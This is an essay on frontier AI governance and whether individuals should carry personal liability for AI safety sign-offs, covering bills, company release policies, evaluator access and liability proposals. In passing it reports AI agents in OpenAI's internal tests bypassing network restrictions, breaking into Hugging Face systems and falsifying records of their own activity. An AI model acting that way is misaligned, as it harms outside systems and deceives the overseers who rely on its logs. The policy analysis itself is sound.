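Anthropic has been promoting a different bill. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence under this draft, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could block a model first and defend the order afterwards. Anthropic has promised to rewrite a passage in its draft that would have overridden some state laws.

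The difference over licences matters most for the people who sign. If evaluators did not need a licence, the government would have no licence to revoke when one endorsed a dangerous model, and developers could more easily find a more agreeable evaluator. But small specialist groups could start work without waiting for the Under Secretary to write regulations and approve their methods.

For now, the only national arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies had signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, have an external auditor assess whether those controls work, and set up a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it left open the possibility of turning these steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert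 and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

The accord's signatories include senior executives such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of SpaceX. They made a promise about how their companies would behave, but none of them endorsed a claim that a particular model was safe.

In early December the White House published deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

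Audit firms have pointed out that the accord requires little of them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who may do the assessments, what makes assessors independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. A firm that had helped to design a company's safeguards could therefore audit them. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would gain from rules that shut out less qualified competitors. An auditor's article for Federal News Network, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), makes a similar appeal, arguing that careless firms will otherwise undercut careful ones. Both auditors have a commercial interest in stricter rules, but their criticisms may still be valid.

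### Who decides to release a model

Executives and committees inside the companies decide whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, then decides and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee can reverse the decision. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI added a requirement in November 2026 for safety cases and for a review each time a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release.

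The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the most important decisions jointly to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. Anthropic has since revised the policy and started publishing regular risk reports.

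Google DeepMind relies on committees to approve safety cases. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires a safety case for any model that reaches certain levels of dangerous capability, and an "appropriate corporate governance body" must judge the case adequate before general release. An outsider would struggle to name one person who made that decision.

OpenAI's arrangement is the closest to the duty-holder system that Britain's armed forces adopted after the Nimrod accident, because the person who accepts the risk can also stop the release. But a military duty holder answers to a separate regulator under rules somebody else wrote, whereas the AI companies wrote these policies themselves and can change them. A California law lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but not the executive who approved the release.

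The companies explain their decisions in system cards, long documents that describe a model's abilities, the tests it went through and its safeguards. They normally publish the cards under their own names, without any individual certifying them.

Securities law may come closer to requiring personal sign-off on AI safety claims than anything in AI policy. A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must file a registration statement signed by its chief executive and most of its directors. The signers can be personally liable to investors for a material misstatement unless they made a reasonable investigation. *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court case on statements of opinion, arose under this rule. In an amended filing in November 2026, Anthropic discussed whether it had reached a threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. If such a statement were misleading,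 shareholders who lost money could sue the people who signed. Someone harmed by one of the company's models could not sue under this rule, because it protects only investors.

### What outside assessors may publish

METR is a non-profit that tests how much frontier models can do on their own and examines developers' claims about risk. Its freedom to publish has grown, but when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff required review and approval of its report.

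In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff much the same access as its own employees and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four "embedded" assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers after a dispute that was partly about contact with METR.

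In its first report under the Anthropic arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it thought the details could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but readers must trust METR's judgment without being able to check it. Despite the redactions, METR also published a review that disagreed with Anthropic, finding that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

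These reports appear under METR's name. METR credits individual authors on some of its research, but nobody there has to certify that a model is safe enough to release. If a report is wrong, METR's reputation may suffer. The published terms give METR no power to prevent a release, so it has less formal influence over Anthropic than an inspecting engineer has over the owner of an English reservoir.

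### Britain's self-driving cars

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already exposes named people to legal liability over the safety of one kind of AI system, self-driving cars. A company that wants approval for such a car must take responsibility for how the car drives and give the government information about its safety.

The company commits a crime if that information is false or misleading in a way that matters to safety, or if it withholds information it should have provided. The Act makes this a more serious offence if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. The company must also nominate an individual to be responsible for the information, and prosecutors can charge that person as well. The nominated individual has a defence if they took reasonable precautions to prevent the offence.

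Suppose a car's software sometimes fails to recognise cyclists at dusk. If the company reports this to the regulator and argues that the risk is small enough, the nominated individual commits no offence, even if the argument proves wrong and a cyclist dies. If the company leaves the failures out of its test results, the nominated individual may have to explain what they did to make sure the results were complete. The offence is much easier to apply than a charge of carelessness because a court does not have to decide how safe a self-driving car should be.

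It also avoids the problem prosecutors faced in the case of Mark Forkner. He could say that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change to MCAS, and that was a complete defence under the fraud laws. A nominated individual who had not been told would also have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to find out.

The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how prosecutors use it or who agrees to be nominated.

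### Clinical safety officers in the NHS

The National Health Service in England has long required a named person to approve the safety of its software. Two national standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the hospitals and other bodies that use their products, require each organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer must be an experienced clinician, such as a doctor or nurse, who has a current professional registration and knows how to manage risk.

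The standards apply to AI tools that affect patients' care. For example, a hospital may want software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. The manufacturer's team lists the hazards in a log, including the possibility that the software will leave out an allergy. For each hazard, the team estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be and explains what will reduce the risk, such as making the doctor confirm the draft. The manufacturer's clinical safety officer reviews this work and approves the safety case. The hospital's clinical safety officer then does the same for how its staff will use the software, since a safeguard that depends on careful checking may fail in a busy emergency department. Senior managers authorise the launch.

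The second review is valuable because the hospital's officer doesn't work for the manufacturer and can see local problems that the manufacturer cannot. The manufacturer's officer, like the unit members at Boeing, may depend on the company for pay and promotion.

The standards do not set a penalty for an officer who approves a bad safety case. But the officer is a registered clinician, whose professional regulator can investigate serious misconduct in this role as in any other. The NHS in effect relies on clinicians' professional licence because software engineers do not have one.

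That works because the software has a definite use, and a doctor is well placed to judge what happens when a patient's notes omit an allergy. Finding the right profession for a frontier model would be harder. A microbiologist could examine whether it helps people make biological weapons, and a security engineer whether it can break into computers, but neither would be qualified to approve the whole safety case.

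## Should frontier AI safety judgments carry personal liability?

Since no existing profession fits frontier AI, some legal scholars want to create a new one with its own licence. Others would make the developer pay for any harm, or would name the people responsible for decisions without making them personally liable for damages.

### Licensing AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has developed the licensing proposal furthest. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) calls for a law that would let only licensed engineers build AI. A board of AI engineers would set the entry requirements, write practice guidelines and investigate complaints. It could fine engineers, put them on probation or take away their licences. People harmed by careless engineering could also sue the engineer for malpractice, the usual American term for professional negligence.

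Courts would judge AI engineers by customary care, meaning what competent colleagues do, rather than by a jury's own idea of what was reasonable. In Sharma's medical example, a jury can't infer that a surgeon was careless just because a patient's broken leg heals shorter than the other. It has to hear from other physicians whether the surgeon followed accepted practice. AI engineers would have the same protection when a model misbehaved despite good work.

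The most attractive part of the proposal is that it might help engineers resist pressure from their employers. A hospital cannot cut its budget so far that its doctors would have to commit malpractice. Similarly, a licensed AI engineer could refuse a release date that left no time for safety checks, and a company that insisted on the date would expose itself to liability. Sharma expects employers to pay for the engineers' insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, so that victims would not be left suing people who could not pay damages.

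*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) uses the Covid-19 pandemic to show what licensing might prevent. Developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. One review examined 62 of these models and found none fit for clinical use, and researchers blamed basic errors in how developers had trained or tested such tools. This is a good argument for licensing people who build medical software, since statisticians already knew how to avoid those errors, but a weaker one for licensing people who build frontier models, because even the best engineers disagree about which tests would be adequate.

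Sharma replies that professions begin with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them later. But customary care is a poor standard when developers are racing each other. If every developer allows two weeks for safety testing, two weeks becomes the custom, and an engineer who followed it has a defence. The board would have to require more than the industry's customary care, and many of its members would probably come from the same few companies.

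### Strict liability first, professional standards later

Bryan Choi, another American law professor, also starts from the lack of agreed standards but instead favours strict liability for now. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) explains that customary care suits essential services such as medicine and law, where mistakes can be severe and no single rule fits every case. Courts tolerate a range of practices in these fields because driving out doctors, for example, would also hurt patients. In Choi's view, AI had not yet become essential, so losing some of it would do society less harm.

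Choi expects courts to relax this rule as AI becomes part of ordinary life. They would then apply a malpractice standard to matters of professional judgment, and ordinary reasonable care wherever experts could agree on a baseline. He thinks AI experts may agree on a baseline more readily than software engineers have, because of how modern models work.

Sharma answers that a young field without consensus needs a profession to make it mature. Strict liability and a profession are easier to combine than this exchange suggests. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for better safety methods without a court having to know what those methods are, and a professional board could later turn them into standards.

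However, strict liability suits companies much better than individuals. No individual could pay for a catastrophe, and a careful signatory would be as liable as a careless one. Choi's premise is also weakening as hospitals and banks come to depend on AI, which by his reasoning brings a professional standard closer.

### Leaving liability with the company

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states, would treat frontier AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, argues that developers are best placed to prevent harm because only they have access to the design choices, training data, test results and control mechanisms. Under the bill, following industry practice would not by itself be a defence, and developers could not use contracts to make their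 customers pay for harm instead.

The bill protects investors and board members who don't manage the work. But it also treats any person who controls a developer through day-to-day authority over building, testing or releasing models as a developer, and its definition of "person" includes individuals. On a literal reading, a chief executive who controlled the company could be liable as a manufacturer, while its safety researchers and outside evaluators would not be.

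Company liability suits frontier developers because many people contribute to a model and the company decides how much testing to pay for. Its main weakness is that a company can pay the damages while the people who made the decision keep their jobs. Boeing paid heavily over the 737 MAX, but no senior executive faced charges. This weakness is a reason to hold executives accountable, but it gives little reason to sue an engineer or an evaluator.

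### Putting a name on every decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to make individuals answerable mainly through records and reviews. Before anyone acted on a consequential decision, the developer would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The record would include choices made long before a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary that named the person who decided but not the people who objected, so that junior staff could object safely.

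Such a record might have helped in an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal tests bypassed restrictions on their network access and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Anyone required to sign a decision to treat the traffic as minor would have had a stronger reason to find out what it was.

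Under the proposal, a serious accident would lead to a public review of how the named person had decided, with sanctions only where warranted. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. They are less cautious in claiming that surgeons, pilots and auditors are all trusted because they sign, and that signing slows none of them down. The studies of audit partners found at most a small improvement in quality from signing, and several found higher fees. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

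### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone collapses to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system may similarly take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

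One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that a signal to close had been sent. Many people blamed the accident on the operators' mistakes, although the operators had been working from misleading instruments.

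A safety researcher at a frontier developer could end up in a similar position. Suppose the researcher signs off on a model based on tests that managers chose, and executives then release it with a new, untested feature. After a disaster, investigators would find the researcher's signature long before they worked out who had added the feature. The executives might even have welcomed the signature for that reason.

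Elish's argument is a reason to match liability to control, not to abolish liability. A chief executive can delay a release, so Elish's objection would not apply to blaming one for ignoring a warning. Even people with little authority control some things. QinetiQ's staff could not ground the Nimrod, but they could have read the reports before endorsing them.

### Why software engineers never got a licence

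American engineers have already tried a milder version of Sharma's plan. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The following year the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the field's main professional societies, opposed licensing as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. In 2000 it withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee's work had become too closely associated with licensing.

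In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002), John Knight and Nancy Leveson, specialists in safety-critical software who had advised the ACM, argued against licensing because the field had no agreed body of knowledge that would ensure an engineer could write safe software. Candidates for an ordinary engineering licence also had to pass a general examination covering subjects such as thermodynamics, which most software engineers never need. A licence could therefore reassure the public without making anyone safer. Other opponents warned that licensed engineers would face malpractice claims with no accepted practice to cite in their defence.

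Supporters went ahead anyway, and a national licensing exam in software engineering opened in 2013. Only 81 people took it across five sittings, and the council that ran it discontinued it after April 2019.

There were few candidates because the industrial exemption let companies sell software without a licence, so hardly anyone needed one. Their absence doesn't prove that an examination could never identify competent engineers. Sharma would make the licence compulsory, which would give engineers a reason to take the examination. But Knight and Leveson's objection would remain, and it is stronger for frontier AI, where engineers have had less time to learn which methods work.

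### Six conditions for personal liability

A bridge engineer usually works to an agreed standard, has full access to the calculations, understands them and can refuse to seal the drawings. If the bridge falls, investigators can normally trace the cause, and an insurer can cover much of the loss. Holding individuals liable for careless judgments is fairest and most useful where all six of these conditions hold, and frontier AI does not fully meet any of them.

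Some agreement on standards already exists. Sharma points out that engineers know how to test for some kinds of bias and how to "red-team" a model, or deliberately attack it to find weaknesses. A board could discipline a signatory who had ordered no red-teaming. It would find it much harder to decide how much red-teaming is enough, or what results would make a model safe to release.

Access is improving, but outsiders still depend on what the developer agrees to show them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. In a September letter to the company, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a report in The New York Times that OpenAI had dictated the terms. According to the letter, METR and another research organisation, Redwood, could see data from only one week of the agents' operation. That might be enough to establish how the break-in happened, but it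 would be a poor basis for certifying that nothing else went wrong in the other weeks, and a careful signatory would have to say so.

### Whether the signatory understands the evidence

Even a signatory with full access may not understand what they are endorsing. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. They argue that it no longer is, because developers are under pressure to move quickly and AI tools can write a coherent case that no human properly understands.

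One proposed remedy is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which a decision-maker claims to understand enough to make a particular decision. It covers the system and its surroundings, the safety argument, the decision, and why the decision-maker is considering that decision and not an alternative. For each of these, the person should be able to explain the reasoning, challenge it, predict what would happen if circumstances changed, and say how the case would then need revising. Proposed tests include defending the safety case without help from AI and finding the flaw in a plausible but faulty argument from an AI tool.

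Nobody can master every part of a large safety case. The statement therefore separates what the person can explain from what they take on trust, and they must justify that trust. They also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must learn enough to understand it, give good grounds for relying on somebody else, or decline to decide.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method in a twelve-week role-play exercise. A fictional company, RobotCorp, wanted to use a Google DeepMind model to write software for robots that work alongside people. Google DeepMind's published safety case argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, but covered only Google's internal use. The team also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. The players decided only whether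 to invest in better safeguards and more evidence, and left the decision about deployment for later.

Encouragingly, preparing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to write. But they devised the tests without taking them, so nobody knows whether a real chief executive could pass. The study also leaves open how far a signatory may rely on other people's judgment. A chief executive might rely on a technology chief, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. The signature would then be better evidence of the chief executive's confidence in colleagues than of the model's safety.

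### The dismissals at OpenAI

A signatory must also be able to refuse to sign without losing their job. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell whether a company's safety staff have that freedom.

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Balesni also worked on, and Wang was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the reasons the researchers say OpenAI gave them. Korbak was told, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though he said that talking to METR was his job. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and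 that its IT department had not acted on her request to remove it.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, the researchers denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its latest model. They feared that their firings would scare colleagues into silence and give the company an excuse to restrict outside auditors.

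OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific violations or link them to METR or the break-in.

Outsiders don't have enough evidence to choose between these accounts. A company has to be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, including people who work on safety. But anyone asked to sign for an OpenAI model now has to guess why these three lost their jobs, and that uncertainty could discourage them from refusing even if OpenAI acted properly.

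An independent panel that could see the confidential evidence and review any signatory's dismissal would reduce the problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further. They would give the power to stop a release to someone who does not report to the chief executive and whom the company cannot dismiss. Sharma's licence would help less, because a company could still dismiss a licensed engineer.

### Tracing the failure and covering the loss

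After the Hyatt walkways fell, investigators could test the steel and calculate why the connections had failed. If somebody released a dangerous virus after questioning several AI models for months, investigators would have to establish which model gave which advice, whether the person could have found it elsewhere, and whether better safety tests would have revealed the danger.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years, and would let a court draw conclusions against a developer that could not produce them. These records would help show how carefully the developer had worked, but not how much difference the model made to the attacker. Logs can also be unreliable. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the agents in OpenAI's tests falsified records of their own activity, and recommend that a separate system record what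 an agent does.

Losses from a wrong safety judgment are only partly insurable. An insurer might cover an auditor's mistaken compliance report up to an agreed limit, but not the cost of a pandemic. Any damages an individual had to pay would therefore need a cap far below the possible harm, and victims would still depend mainly on the developer or the government for compensation.

### Rewording a claim about biological weapons

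How much these problems matter depends on what the signatory asserts. For example, nobody could responsibly sign the claim "this model cannot materially help build a biological weapon" as it stands. "Cannot" covers every future user and every way to bypass the safeguards, and "materially" could mean anything from saving a student a few hours of research to supplying a step that an expert had failed to work out. The table shows how a careful drafter might reword the claim, using invented test results.

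| | Possible wording | Who could sign | Suitable sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fact** | "In August, 40 biology students attempted five planning tasks. Those with the model completed 24 per cent, and those with only a search engine completed 21 per cent." | The person who ran the test | Liability for dishonesty only |
| **Compliance finding** | "The developer ran every biological test that its published framework required, and no result reached the level at which the framework demands stronger safeguards." | The lead auditor at an audit firm | Damages for carelessness, up to a cap, and professional discipline |
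| **Opinion** | "Having examined the tests listed here, I consider that the model with its present safeguards would add little to what a biology graduate could already do. I could not assess its value to an expert." | A biosecurity specialist at a non-profit evaluator or university | Liability for dishonesty, and a ban on signing after seriously careless work |
| **Acceptance of risk** | "I have read the evidence and the objections. I accept the remaining risk on the company's behalf and authorise the release." | The chief executive | A fine or ban for failing to take reasonable steps, while the company pays any damages |

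No regime has tried these combinations on frontier AI, so we can only predict who would agree to sign. We can use the acceptance model to do this by considering what each group would gain and could lose.

Most people would probably sign the statement of fact, since honest signatories would have little to fear. The developer's own staff would have to sign for some of the most important experiments. OpenAI says some of its worst-case tests need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major developers have, so it asked outside assessors to review the methods and evidence. Those assessors could certify that they had done the review, but not that the results were correct. Non-profit evaluators and academics would readily sign for tests they had run themselves, as scientists do when they publish. Audit firms would avoid running biology experiments, but might certify that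 the published figures matched the developer's records. If the law added damages for honest mistakes, the academics would probably be the first to stop signing, because they have other work and may not be insured against such claims.

The compliance finding is easy to sign partly because its claim, like that of the audit in Illinois, is so modest. Audit firms would be the most eager to sign it because it resembles work they already do, it refers to a specific document, and a liability cap would let them insure the risk. Small non-profits might decline if the cap were more than they could insure, and most academics would find the work dull. The developer's compliance staff could prepare a similar statement for internal use, but they would be assessing their own company's work.

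The opinion is the most useful to the public and the hardest to obtain. Most academics and non-profits would refuse to give one if they faced uncapped damages for carelessness. An audit firm might hire a biologist and sign something so hedged that readers learned little from it. Limiting damages to cases of dishonesty would probably bring back the non-profits and some academics. "Dishonesty" would have to include claiming to have examined evidence that the signatory had never opened. The immunity in the FRONTIER Act might excuse such a claim. If specialists read the evidence but did the work very badly, a panel could judge how they had reached their opinion and ban them from future sign-offs.

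Some evaluators would refuse even then, for good scientific reasons. When OpenAI released an earlier model, o1, neither of two outside evaluators would vouch for its safety, according to *OpenAI's Latest Threats Make a Mockery of Its Claims to Openness*, an article by the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group. Apollo Research had no test that could support such a promise, and METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities in the time it had. Neither evaluator faced a liability rule of this kind, so their caution probably reflected real weaknesses in the evidence.

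The developer's own specialists may know more than any outsider. In August 2026, OpenAI disputed a report that it had disbanded the team responsible for catastrophic risks. A spokesperson said the company had a research leader for biological and chemical capabilities, who reported to the head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Someone in that post would probably sign an opinion if the company indemnified them and let them record their doubts. But readers should give that opinion less weight than an outsider's, because the company decides the specialist's pay and promotion.

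Academics, evaluators and auditors should all decline to accept the remaining risk, and most probably would. They have no authority to decide how much danger the public should tolerate, and they cannot delay the release. OpenAI's framework already gives this decision to the chief executive or someone they choose. Most chief executives would sign, because refusing would mean giving up either the release or the job. They might prefer to pass the task to the head of safety, who could feel unable to refuse and would then take the blame for a decision someone else controlled. To prevent that, the law would have to require the signature of the person with the final say over the release.
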